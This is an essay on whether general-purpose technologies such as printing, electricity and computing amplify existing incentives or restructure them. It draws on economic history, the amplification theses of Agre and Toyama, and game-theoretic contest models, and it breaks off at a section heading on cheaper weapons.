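# Do general-purpose technologies amplify existing incentives or restructure them?

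## General-purpose technologies, incentives and two kinds of change

Economists call technologies such as steam power and electricity general-purpose because they spread through most of an economy and keep improving for decades. Researchers disagree about how these technologies change society. Some think they only strengthen the aims, capacities and conflicts that a society already has. The information scholars Philip Agre and Kentaro Toyama have argued something close to this about computing. Others think they change which actions are rewarded and who benefits, which creates new conflicts.

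The printing press illustrates the difference. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor of theology at Wittenberg, attacked the Church's sale of indulgences, which remitted punishment for sin. Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher, had made some of the same complaints a century earlier, and a Church council had him burned in 1415, some decades before Gutenberg's press. Luther died of natural causes, and much of Germany left the Roman Church. Perhaps the press amplified one side of an old dispute. Or perhaps it changed who could win a dispute with Rome, because cheap pamphlets gave critics a much better chance of bypassing the bishops and winning over ordinary readers.

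The facts fit both readings. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, separate a technology's structural consequences, which follow from its mechanism, from its contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Thousands of identical copies were a structural consequence of the press. The split in the Church was contingent, they argue, because it also required translation into the spoken languages and the protection of local princes. That is a fair warning against crediting the press with everything, but it doesn't decide between the two readings, because even if the press helped only heretics whom a prince protected, it would still have changed what was wise for them to do.

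### Three criteria and the electric motor

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) sets out the criteria that most later work starts from. A general-purpose technology performs some generic function, such as turning a shaft or switching a circuit, that many industries use or could use. It keeps getting better or cheaper at that function. It also makes invention more profitable for the industries that use it, and their inventions make it more profitable to improve the technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this last property innovational complementarity.

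Their clearest example is the electric motor, which accounted for less than 5 percent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80 percent by 1930. Electricity grew cheaper and motors more efficient over those years, but most of the gain came from rearranging factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned a long shaft, belts ran from the shaft to the machines, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand near the power source. Once each machine had its own small motor, the owner could arrange the machines in the order in which the work passed through them. Factory owners had to invent this improvement themselves, because they couldn't buy it from a motor manufacturer.

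Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, describe textile firms that at first used an electric motor to turn their existing shafts. They date the arrival of electricity to 1894, with the hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls, and find that American productivity figures began to rise only after 1915, as secondary motors and central power grids spread. An IMF article (2025) makes the same point about steam power, which meant moving workers into factories, and computers, which meant changing how firms handle their administration. An electric motor gave the owner a cheaper version of the same mill when it turned the old shaft, but a different layout became the best one when individual machines had their own motors.

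These technologies differ from inventions that are merely popular because they require users to keep inventing. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the dynamo with the light bulb, which raised output per hour as it spread but stopped adding to growth once everybody had one. The requirement also links the incentives of users and producers. A better motor raises the reward for redesigning a factory, and a redesigned factory raises the reward for building better motors. Since neither side collects the whole benefit it creates for the other, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect both to invent too little and too late if they deal with each other only as buyer and seller. Their model covers invention and growth but does not address which groups come into conflict.

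### Doubts about the category

The line between general-purpose technologies and others is not very sharp. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so the difference can't be one of kind. The economic historian Alexander Field goes further. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, quote two of his examples that are awkward for the concept. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, had a single purpose but arguably enormous consequences, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but hardly any consequences. Field also doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a class at all.

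Bekar and colleagues defend the category of general-purpose technologies by redefining it with six characteristics. The technology evolves together with a cluster of others that support it. It makes further technologies possible, and some of those transform economic, social or political life. It has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude. The felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify because other pens are close substitutes for it. The cotton gin isn't a counterexample, because Bekar and colleagues never claimed that only general-purpose technologies have large effects.

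The requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes is the weakest part of this definition. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) point out in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* that gas and electricity competed hard for the household market in the 1930s, yet everyone counts electricity as general-purpose. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of an earlier book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, Mokyr (2006) asks why their list includes ships but not screws, which go into almost every machine.

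Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared electric power in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely from country to country. Bekar and colleagues answer that some early models predicted a productivity surge, but it was never part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. That seems right, and it means the category still describes how a technology spreads and develops, though it doesn't predict the technology's effects.

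Anyone asking about conflict has reason to be wary of defining these technologies partly by their transformation of economic, social or political life, which is one of the six characteristics. That definition would come close to settling in advance whether they restructure anything. The three original criteria leave the question open, and an example from Bekar and colleagues shows why it should stay open. They count the laser as a general-purpose technology because it is used in shops, hospitals and observatories, but it caused little disruption because it fitted into the existing economy. *AI and the Economy* (2026) and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) conclude, probably correctly, that artificial intelligence meets the three criteria, but the laser meets them too, so meeting them does not show that AI will restructure anything.

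### How well the historical cases fit

The internet is a fairly uncontroversial example. It began in a narrow use, improved for decades and prompted inventions in nearly every trade, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it beside steam engines and electricity. Printing qualifies if a technology can have a single use, provided that most of the economy has that use. Bekar and colleagues allow this, which means the railway qualifies too. Mokyr objects that electric power goes into the making of other goods, whereas a press only reproduces information. This difference matters a good deal in explaining economic growth, but less in explaining the Reformation, because the disputants needed copies of texts.

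The cotton gin doesn't fit the definition of a general-purpose technology, and the telegraph fits it only partly. The telegraph did nothing but send messages, and Bekar and colleagues mention it only as an early application of electricity, which later became a general source of power. Still, merchants, newspapers, railways and governments all came to rely on it. The factory system is on the National Science Board's list, though Mokyr wonders whether "factory production" is a technique at all.

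Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, is better described as an enabling technology within computing. Cave and colleagues apply that term to general-purpose technologies as a whole, but here it means only a component that makes certain uses of a larger technology safe enough for people to adopt. Online card payments depend on cryptography in this way. Modern cryptography in turn depends on computers and would have very few users without them.

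It still belongs in the comparison, as does the cotton gin, because a technology doesn't need many uses to change incentives. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give the extreme example of nuclear weapons. Few people would call them a general-purpose technology, but they changed the calculations behind any war between great powers, and nobody has found a way to reverse that change. A narrow technology can even be easier to study. Cryptography alters who can read a message, and one can ask who gained from that without having to separate it from many other effects.

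### Incentives and restructuring

A payoff is everything an actor stands to gain or lose by a course of action, as the actor sees it. This includes money, safety, reputation and the hope of salvation. A strategy is a plan of action, including what to do when others respond. An incentive is the difference in payoff that leads an actor to choose one course over another.

Suppose a printer can earn 10 guilders from a month of printing Latin prayer books for the bishop, or 6 from a month of printing German pamphlets. If only money matters, the incentive to work for the bishop is 4 guilders. If a better press doubles both earnings, to 20 and 12, the incentive doubles too, and the printer keeps working for the bishop with more energy than before. Suppose instead that the new press suits short, quick jobs, so that pamphlets bring in 13 guilders and prayer books still 10. The printer now switches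 to pamphlets. In both cases the printer is trying to earn the most money, so observing that people pursued their old aims with a new technology does little to show whether it amplified their incentives or restructured them.

Restructuring is the second kind of change, in which a different strategy becomes the best one. The word also covers changes in who can take part and who depends on whom. One technology can cause all of these changes, as the three-masted sailing ship did in an example that Bekar and colleagues discuss at length. The ship made the sea route to Asia practical, so carrying goods overland and selling them at the fairs of Champagne stopped being a merchant's best plan. The voyages needed a great deal of capital, which northern European markets raised partly from less wealthy investors, who had played no part in long-distance trade. Buyers of Asian goods also stopped depending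 on the trading system that Venice had built up over centuries. Bekar and colleagues use this history to show that the ship meets their definition, and they do not try to measure how much it contributed to these changes. The example still shows how much the changes can differ, since a merchant could adapt by switching routes but Venice could not regain its position that way.

A technology may also amplify incentives in some relations and restructure them in others. Qadri and colleagues note that the telegraph shortened the time between an event and the news of it, while in commodity markets it reorganised trading and gave rise to modern financial speculation. Whether the telegraph amplified or restructured incentives therefore depends on whose incentives are meant, and in which business.

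### Existing and new conflicts

A conflict has parties, the actors who contend with one another, and stakes, the things they contend over. A conflict is existing if both its parties and its stakes predate the technology, and new if either does not. Actors count as parties only if they contend with one another. Spain and the Aztec empire both existed before any Spanish ship crossed the Atlantic, but they had no quarrel, so the war between them was new.

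Restructuring incentives is different from creating a new conflict, though the two often happen together. A technology can restructure an existing conflict by changing which strategy is best, which can let the weaker side win even though the parties and the stakes stay the same. A new conflict is much more likely when the technology lets in someone who could not take part before.

Old disputes that acquire a mass public are hard to classify. For example, two schools of theologians might have argued for a century, in Latin, over whether a priest can forgive sins. Then pamphlets in the spoken language appear, and within a few years tens of thousands of laypeople have an opinion. The stake is the same, but whether the parties are the same depends on what the laypeople do. If they argue in taverns and cheer for one school, they are an audience, and the existing conflict continues with more people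 talking about it. If they stop paying their priests or drive them out of town, they have become a party. One workable test is that the conflict is new once the two schools can no longer end it by agreeing with each other.

A dispute can be new even when its subject hasn't changed. If the subject alone decided the matter, almost every war would count as old, since people have always fought over land, faith and rank. But one more ally shouldn't make a conflict new, because long conflicts pick up allies all the time. A dispute counts as new only if the technology brought in a party whose consent a settlement would now require.

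The check can also contradict first impressions. Suppose that peasants in the same country start quoting scripture from the pamphlets to their landlords and demand lower rents. This conflict is an existing one, because peasants and landlords were fighting over rents long before anyone printed a pamphlet, even though peasants quoting scripture looks like the newest development.

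## The argument that technology only amplifies

According to the amplification thesis, technology magnifies the human and institutional forces already present in a society and adds no direction of its own. The peasants who quoted pamphlets at their landlords would be a typical case. Philip Agre developed the idea to explain what the internet was doing to politics. Kentaro Toyama, who spent several years at Microsoft Research India studying how poor people use technology, later restated it more bluntly as a law. Agre's version leaves far more room for upheaval, though the two sound similar.

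### Agre's amplification model

Agre (1998), in *Yesterday's tomorrow*, responded to people who expected the internet to transform institutions such as universities quickly and completely. They had in mind something like the economist Joseph Schumpeter's creative destruction, in which upstart companies drive out established ones. Agre objected that Schumpeter was describing firms, which can disappear while the markets they trade in carry on. An institution such as the market, the family or contract law is a set of roles and rules that many other arrangements depend on, so replacing it all at once may be impossible. Agre thought people might instead pick out the uses of the internet that let them do more of what they already did.

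Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, argues that an institution gives its members both goals and customary ways of pursuing them. A lobbyist, for instance, learns to want a bill passed and to assemble a coalition to pass it. When email arrives, the lobbyist uses it to assemble coalitions faster, and rivals have to speed up too. Nobody needed a new aim to use email, and Agre thinks it would probably have gone unused if nobody had been able to connect it to an existing one. Agre calls the combined effect of many people acting in such organised ways a force, which grows when thousands of them adopt a technology for the same purpose.

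The forces do not all grow by the same amount, and many of them conflict. Agre's best example is opinion research. Candidates want a majority, but not one so broad that parts of it defect, so they compete for a few percent of voters in the middle. Cheaper research lets both sides do this more precisely, which makes elections closer. Agre attributes part of the crisis over the 2000 American presidential election to this tendency, since the margin was smaller than the error of the old voting machines. But in many states party strategists also draw the electoral districts, and the same research helps them draw districts their party can't lose. Because better polling can make races either more or less competitive, Agre thinks it is a badly posed question to ask what effect the internet will have on "the political process".

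An institution also rests on a settlement among the groups inside it, which suited the earlier balance of forces. Once some of those forces have grown, Agre writes, "existing accommodations become untenable". The institution may then collapse, split up or lose its functions to a rival, and people form their next plans around whatever emerges. Agre complains that other writers use "amplification" as though it meant inertia, when the word ordinarily suggests an increase that could get dangerously out of hand.

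### Who gained from computers in city hall

Agre contrasts amplification with a theory that predicts much less change, which Danziger and colleagues (1982) called reinforcement politics. *Computers and politics* reported on their project at the University of California, Irvine, which studied computing in American local government between 1973 and 1978. They found that the groups already dominant in a city shaped its computer systems, and that the systems then left the distribution of power roughly unchanged.

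Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, had already published figures from this research. They used data collected in 1976 in 42 cities of more than 50,000 people. Investigators visited each city, interviewed officials, read files, and judged whether computing had raised or lowered each official's influence. There were five rival predictions about who would gain:

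- professional managers, who could use computers to watch their subordinates
- planners, who understood the machines
- elected politicians, who had formal authority over them
- all of these officials together
- whoever was already in charge of the particular city

Computing had changed somebody's influence in about four-fifths of the cities. Planners and managers had each gained in about 27 percent of them and mayors in 19 percent, so no one kind of official generally gained. A gain for one had little to do with gains for the others. Kraemer and Dutton found a clearer pattern when they compared cities with different forms of government. Computing tended to help the mayor in cities run by a strong mayor, and the manager in cities where the council employed a professional one. In larger cities, whose departments had more independence, influence moved from the manager towards the planners and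 departments.

This is fairly good evidence, because it shows similar technology having different effects under different institutions. But it comes from a single round of visits to cities that were already fairly computerised, and the investigators relied on their own judgement to measure influence. Some influence also shifted. City councils lost influence in 20 percent of the cities and gained it in only 5 percent. Kraemer and Dutton attribute the advantage of appointed staff over elected politicians to earlier reforms, which had strengthened professional administrators before the computers came. That may be right, but if every winner is found afterwards to have been powerful already, the theory needs a measure of power taken before anyone knows who won, and the city's form of government is only a rough one.

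It is easier to observe what the cities bought than who had influence. *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations* (Kraemer and Kling, 1985) reports a survey of more than 700 local governments, about 80 percent of which replied. By 1975 almost all of the larger ones had computerised their accounting and revenue collection, but only about a fifth had done anything similar for libraries and parks. Of the 264 applications that at least one local government had used, about 19 percent served the public directly without exerting much control over it, but these made up only about 12 percent of what governments ran. Local governments could have chosen from a wider range of programs, but they mostly chose ones that helped them do what they already did.

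Agre does not dispute such findings but thinks users of the reinforcement model ask too coarse a question. They typically start from a complaint about democracy, such as that too few citizens take part, and report that nothing has changed if the technology hasn't fixed it. A forecast that established politicians and news organisations will dominate the internet could come true even as newspapers shrink, the news cycle speeds up and parties build their own video studios. In Agre's model, all of these changes are worth explaining, and it remains open whether they will eventually add up to a different political system.

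City governments are also a poor basis for generalising because newcomers can't replace them. Kraemer and King (2003), in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, reviewed 35 years of research and found that computing had continued to strengthen whoever ran the city, whether a manager, a mayor or commissioners. In business, by contrast, Dell, Amazon and other newcomers had forced whole industries to reorganise. Kraemer and King explain the difference by arguing that markets let an outsider with a better method destroy an established firm, whereas destroying a government in this way would severely harm the public. A study of city governments could therefore detect influence moving between officials, but was very unlikely to detect the restructuring that happens when a newcomer displaces them all.

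### The telephone

Agre's other main support comes from the sociologist Claude Fischer's history of the American telephone up to 1940. According to *America Calling*, a review of the book by Reed (2000), Fischer combined company records, advertisements and statistical analysis of census and voter records with case studies of three towns in northern California. The companies at first marketed the telephone as a practical tool. In the 1920s, after noticing that more Americans were buying cars than telephones, they began to advertise it for sociable conversation, which was what their customers used it for. Agre quotes Fischer's conclusion that Americans used the telephone "to widen and deepen existing social patterns rather than to alter them".

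But Fischer also found that the telephone had helped move social life out of public places and into the home. Reed calls some of the sampling questionable, but the more important limitation here is that Fischer studied private customers, and friends who telephone each other are not usually competing. Two wholesalers who telephone the same supplier are competing, and if one gets the news first, the other may have to change its whole way of buying. The finding about households is convincing, but only for people whose gains did not come at someone else's expense.

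### Toyama's law and its arithmetic

In 2011 Toyama, in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, applied the idea to foreign aid, where donors hoped that computers would make up for missing teachers, doctors and honest officials. Toyama argues that technology multiplies what people are able and willing to do, but cannot replace ability or will where it is lacking. Toyama's 2015 book *Geek Heresy* calls this the Law of Amplification. A review by Seliger (2015), also titled *Geek Heresy*, quotes the book's comparison of technology to a car jack, which widens a gap, rather than to a bridge. Toyama's *Can Technology End Poverty?* extends the claim beyond computers to guns, factories and democracy. Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, reports a similar view, that AI's future depends on what people choose.

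The claim can be written as result = technology × capacity × motivation. Suppose two people are equally motivated, so motivation is 1 for both, but one has a capacity of 10 and the other a capacity of 2.

| | Stronger person | Weaker person | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 to 1 |
| It triples both results | 30 | 6 | 24 | 5 to 1 |
| It adds 5 to both results | 15 | 7 | 8 | about 2 to 1 |
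| It triples only the weaker person's result | 10 | 6 | 4 | less than 2 to 1 |

Equal access to a tool that triples results widens the gap from 8 to 24. The weaker person's results also triple, and the ratio between the two stays the same, so whether this counts as growing inequality depends on whether the gap or the ratio matters. People who expect equal access to reduce inequality are in effect assuming that the technology adds the same amount for everyone. A tool that only multiplies can still narrow the gap if only the weaker person receives it, which complicates Toyama's argument. Toyama accepts that donors could try this but gives three reasons why it seldom works.

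The first is unequal access, which is harder to correct than it looks. Technology costs money to maintain and replace as well as to buy, and companies design it for customers who can pay. Toyama notes that Africa has an estimated 2,000 or more languages, yet almost all the software used there is in European languages. A free computer doesn't much help people who can't read those languages.

Unequal capacity remains even when access is equal. Toyama asks the reader to imagine an academic researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village, each with a computer, an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. Despite having identical equipment, the researcher would raise far more because of better education, richer acquaintances and more confidence. This is persuasive about fundraising, where success depends mostly on acquaintances. But if the task were to add up a thousand numbers,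 the same two computers would almost eliminate the difference between a good and a bad arithmetician. A tool that performs the skilled part of a task itself does not multiply the user's skill, which is why studies disagree about whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more.

Unequal motivation is the most delicate of the three. Aid workers who put computers in villages were surprised that people used them to watch films and play games instead of taking language lessons. Toyama points out that well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings on self-improvement either, and that entertainment is even more attractive after fourteen hours of manual labour. Some people do use their phones to study or manage investments, but Toyama thinks these habits are more common among those who are already doing well.

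### Telecentres and schools

Telecentres, a kind of internet cafe set up in poor villages by governments, charities and companies, were a serious attempt to direct technology to the people who had least of it. Campaigners wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. In one success, a centre in southern India arranged a video call between a farmer and a university expert that saved the farmer's okra crop, worth over a hundred dollars to someone living on a dollar or two a day. But most centres could not cover running costs of around a hundred dollars a month, and many closed within months or a few years.

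All three of Toyama's mechanisms appear in the record. Centres usually stood in the busy upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste villagers away. The customers were mostly educated young men who could work the machines and read the language on the screen. They mostly wanted entertainment. The centres that lasted nearly always had a devoted charity or a gifted entrepreneur behind them, and Toyama calls having such a person the best single predictor of success. That finding is useful to a donor but weaker as a test of the theory, because people tend to recognise a gifted entrepreneur by the survival of the business. Public libraries in the United States offer a cleaner comparison. Their computers seem to benefit people on low incomes, and Toyama attributes this to better basic education and stronger institutions, which researchers could measure in advance.

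The caste example also suggests that outcomes depend on more than capacity and motivation. In *Kentaro Toyama*, a review of the 2015 book, Roberts (2016) admires its case studies but objects that it concentrates on human talent and says too little about inequalities of race, gender and class. Other villagers keep out a lower-caste villager who is able to use the computer and wants to. Toyama accurately counts this as a problem of access, but access here depends on who has power over whom as well as on who owns a machine.

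For schools, Toyama relies on the education researcher Mark Warschauer, who studied computers in American schools and in several other countries. Warschauer found that computers could improve teaching where a school was well run and its teachers were strong, but did nothing or made matters worse in schools that struggled with the basics. The law doesn't explain the harm, because it predicts a small benefit in a weak school, and multiplying a small positive number never makes it negative. Toyama's explanation, in the passage that Seliger quotes, is that children want both to learn and to be distracted, and that computers amplify both desires. A good teacher keeps the desire to learn stronger. This explanation is plausible, but a theory with two opposite forces can accommodate any result unless someone measures them before the computers arrive.

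### Strong and weak amplification

"Amplification" can refer to a strong claim or a much weaker one. The strong claim is that the same actors and strategies stay on top and only the size of the results changes. The reinforcement model comes close to this claim about the distribution of power, as does Toyama's law about rich and poor. Agre holds the weaker claim, that technology acts only through existing forces, but magnifying those forces may change the institution itself.

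The weak and strong versions give different results when forces oppose each other, as Agre's often do, rather than working side by side like Toyama's two people. Suppose that a bishop's supporters push with a force of 10 and his critics with a force of 8, so the bishop prevails by 2. A printing press then doubles the first force to 20 and triples the second to 24, and the critics prevail by 4. The weak version holds because both parties, their aims and their quarrel existed before the press, but the strong version fails because the losing side now wins. Weak amplification is therefore compatible with restructuring and is not a reason to expect continuity.

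A technology that brought down a leading actor, or made the best strategy no longer the best, would fairly clearly count against the strong version. Dell is a reasonable candidate. Personal computer makers had been suffering from alternating gluts and shortages. Dell reorganised production around demand, an approach that suited the internet, and the others copied it after losing market share. Kraemer and King add that falling profits had already unsettled the industry, so the internet was not the only cause, but the best way to run such a company had certainly changed.

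The weak version is much harder to refute. Agre applies it even to the personal computer. Lee Felsenstein, one of its inventors, was an activist who wanted to relieve the volunteers who kept lists of events for political movements. On Agre's account, Felsenstein was amplifying an existing wish to post notices in one place, and other people then took up the machine for their own purposes. Described this way, hardly any invention could be a counterexample, because somebody always wanted something beforehand. Agre (1999), in *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World*, concedes that a sceptic can look at almost any single use of the internet and call it nothing new. Anything new is likely to appear later, when the balance of forces behind an institution breaks down. Agre advises forecasters to survey those forces first, but also admits that they may be hard to see until the balance starts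 to shift, so a forecaster who follows this advice could easily miss the force that matters.

Even the weak version can be tested, because if technology has no direction of its own, the same technology should have different effects where institutions differ. The city studies tested this and mostly supported the theory. If computers had shifted power to the planners under both strong mayors and professional managers, the better explanation would have been that computers favour the people who understand them. The city councils' losses weakly suggest an effect that is the same across institutions.

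Unwanted email, an example from Agre's own 1998 essay, is a more awkward case. The cost of paper and postage had always limited junk mail. Email removed that limit, and the volume soon became a nuisance almost everywhere. Advertisers had long wanted to reach strangers, as the weak version requires, but recipients had wanted to be left alone for just as long. Email favoured the advertisers because an extra copy cost the sender almost nothing, whatever the local institutions were like. It seems more accurate to say that a technology has no aims of its own but can still favour some people's aims over others', which is a kind of direction that the amplification thesis, as usually stated, rules out.

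### When technology changes what people want

Technology helps to form people's capacity and intent, which both versions of the argument treat as things that people bring to it. Toyama cites studies in India which found that cable television gave rural women more power in their lives, and work by anthropologists which found that programmes with urban values shift attitudes in the countryside. Toyama also accepts that motivation depends on upbringing and surroundings. A farmer whose harvest has always depended more on pests and weather than on effort may sensibly conclude that effort is pointless. If a new irrigation pump made the harvest depend more on effort, the farmer's motivation might rise, and the technology would then have changed the motivation that it was supposed only to amplify.

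Toyama could answer that some of these effects began with somebody's intentions. The Population Media Center, for example, produces soap operas to change attitudes to birth control and health, so the change in its viewers amplifies the intent of its producers. That answer doesn't work for commercial cable television, whose owners were selling entertainment. Agre has a better reply, which is to take events one step at a time. At each step, people act on the goals they have then. The results alter the institution, which then teaches somewhat different goals, and people bring those to the next technology. Agre already says that institutions teach people what to want, so the objection fits into the model fairly easily.

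This reply limits the amplification argument to short periods. Agre quotes the sociologist Craig Calhoun's remark that the internet will mainly let people do more of what they were already organised to do, "especially in the short to medium term". Over a generation, whether a technology seems to amplify an existing force or create a new one depends on when observation begins. Suppose that a girl in an Indian village grows up with cable television and expects more say in family decisions than her mother had. A researcher who arrives when she buys her first mobile phone will record that expectation as an existing force that the phone amplifies, whereas one who started before television came would have recorded it as new.

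## When lower costs change which strategy pays

Somebody nearly always wanted a thing before the technology for it arrived, so it is better to compare people's choices than their wishes. One can ask which strategy had the highest payoff for each actor before and after the technology. If no actor's best strategy has changed and no new actors have joined in, the technology has probably only amplified existing incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows which changes in payoffs can change an actor's best strategy.

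### Two merchants and a fast rider

Suppose two merchants in the same port buy grain from the same inland towns. Each can wait for the ordinary post or hire a fast rider for 5. If both wait, each earns 6. If only one hires a rider, that merchant gets to the best grain first and earns 10 before paying the rider, while the other earns 2. If both hire riders, neither gets ahead, and each earns 6 before paying. The table gives their profits after paying riders, with the first merchant's profit first.

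| | Second merchant waits | Second merchant hires a rider |
|---|---|---|
| First merchant waits | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| First merchant hires a rider | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first merchant does better by waiting, whatever the second one does, because 6 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 1. The same is true for the second merchant, so both wait. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

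If every payoff is five times as large, waiting earns 30 where hiring a rider earns 25, and 10 where hiring earns 5, so both merchants still wait. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the general rule that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number never changes that player's best choices. The multiplier can differ between players. If one merchant's payoffs rise tenfold and the other's only double, the gap between them becomes large, but still neither hires a rider. This is purely strong amplification, so growing inequality doesn't by itself show that anyone's incentives have been restructured.

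Tewolde also proves that, apart from adding a constant that depends only on what the opponents do, no other way of changing each payoff separately is safe in every game. Other changes may still be harmless in a particular game. If the price of a rider falls from 5 to 4.5, the payoffs no longer keep their proportions, but waiting remains best. The merchants' choice changes only when the price drops below 4. At a price of 2, a merchant who hires a rider earns 8 instead of 6 if the other waits, and 4 instead of 2 if the other also hires one. Both therefore hire riders and earn 4 each, down from 6 when riders were expensive.

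### Thresholds

The price of 4 is a threshold, the point at which a gradual change in cost or gain makes a different strategy the best one. Thresholds also apply to single decisions. For example, a warehouse raid that costs 8 and has a 10 percent chance of bringing in 50 doesn't pay, because its expected gain is only 5.

| | Expected gain | Cost | Does the raid pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 8 | No |
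| The gain doubles | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| The gain and the cost both double | 10 | 16 | No |

A raid is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. If that product is 5 and the cost is 8, the expected loss is 3, and doubling both the gain and the cost raises it to 6. With the original chance and gain, the cost has to fall below 5 before raids start. A fall from 8 to 5.5 would not be enough, but a further fall to 4.5 would. The same condition applies to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

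Forecasters therefore need to know not only that something is getting cheaper but also how far each actor is from the threshold at which it would change strategy, which is usually much harder to find out. They also should not expect a sudden jump in the records. If a thousand possible raiders face slightly different costs, they start raiding one after another, so the number of raids rises smoothly even though each raider's decision is abrupt.

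The rule about multiplying applies to the value people place on payoffs, which may differ from the amount of money. Most people value a second 50 less than the first. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson and colleagues, 2022) shows that if this effect is strong enough, competitors will spend more than a small prize is worth in money and much less than a large one is. So a technology that doubled every sum of money in a dispute could still change what people do.

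### The contest model

The 10 percent chance in the raid was fixed, but in most conflicts the chance of success depends on how hard each side tries. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple formula for this in 1980, for two people bidding for a political favour. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits have the same structure. If one side puts in effort x and the other puts in y, the first side's chance of winning is

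x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. A side that makes twice its rival's effort wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1 and 80 percent if m is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a derivation of the formula in which a higher m means less noise, so luck matters less and effort matters more.

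If each unit of effort costs 1 and the prize is worth V to each side, both sides add effort until another unit costs as much as it adds to their expected winnings. When both efforts equal x, another unit adds mV/(4x), where m is the contest's decisiveness, so they stop at x = mV/4. For a prize of 100, each side spends 12.5 if m is 0.5, 25 if m is 1 and 50 if m is 2. Each side always wins half the time, but its expected profit falls from 37.5 to 25 and then to 0 as m rises, because at m = 2 the two sides together spend as much as the prize is worth.

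The formula fails when m is above 2. If m is 3, each side would have to spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, an expected loss of 25, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spent nothing, its rival could win by spending very little, and the first side would then gain by competing again. No pair of fixed amounts leaves both sides without a reason to change. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that the same is true for any number of contestants when m is above 2 for everyone, because each side that took part would need a better than even chance of winning, which two sides can't have at once.

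The two sides can instead vary their spending unpredictably. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists and that the two sides never spend more than the prize on average. They compared their result with an experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which people competed for 8 dollars. At a decisiveness of 1, participants spent an average of 2.24 dollars each, close to the predicted 2. At a decisiveness of 3, they spent 3.34 dollars, while the corrected theory predicts about 3.90 and the failed formula 6. The match isn't exact, and the experiment let people add to their bids as they went along, which the model doesn't allow. But spending rose with decisiveness and stayed well below the failed formula's prediction.

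### When one side has lower costs

Technologies seldom help both sides equally, so the case with unequal costs is more useful. Suppose each unit of effort costs one side 1 and the other side 3, and m is 1. Corchón's *The theory of contests* shows that two sides who value the prize equally will spend the same amount of money. The side with the lower cost therefore gets three times as much effort and wins 75 percent of the time. The table shows the results for other costs and levels of decisiveness, with the prize still at 100.

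| Unit costs | Decisiveness | Cheaper side wins | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 75% | 18.75 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 75% | 18.75 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 1 | 60% | 24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 63% | 11.6 |

Halving both sides' costs doesn't change their chances of winning. Each side can buy twice as much effort with the same money, and only the ratio between their efforts matters. The rule about multiplying payoffs doesn't cover this case, because the costs change and the prize doesn't. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that a cost both sides share drops out of the equations when effort is measured in money instead of units. An observer who saw twice as many soldiers or pamphlets might well conclude, wrongly, that the chances had changed too.

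Halving only the weaker side's cost reduces the stronger side's chance of winning from 75 to 60 percent and raises total spending from 37.5 to 48. Spending rises because the weaker side has more reason to compete and the stronger side has to respond. A technology that helps the weaker side can therefore make a conflict both more even and more wasteful.

Greater decisiveness, by contrast, magnifies an existing advantage, whichever side has it. With the original costs of 1 and 3, the side with lower costs wins 63 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 0.5 and 75 percent at 1. Both sides also put in more effort, but it seems wrong to call that restructuring, since they are doing more of the same thing and the same side stays ahead. A change in effort counts here as a change of strategy only if a side drops out, enters or switches to a different kind of effort. As decisiveness rises further,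 the weaker side's expected profit falls, reaching zero at about 1.25, and beyond that point it will sometimes do better not to compete.

Greater wealth is a less reliable advantage than lower costs. In Toyama's arithmetic, a person with more capacity always gets proportionately more out of a tool. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model in which two sides divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over everything they produce. If one side starts with 120, the other with 80 and m is 1, each puts 50 into fighting and expects to end up with 50 in goods. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gets more out of fighting than out of producing, so it devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting. The result disappears if the gap is too wide (here, if the poorer side has less than a third of what the richer one has), and it needn't hold if the two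 sides' production is combined in a more complicated way. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that the rich will win every contest that a technology intensifies.

### When cheaper weapons end a peace

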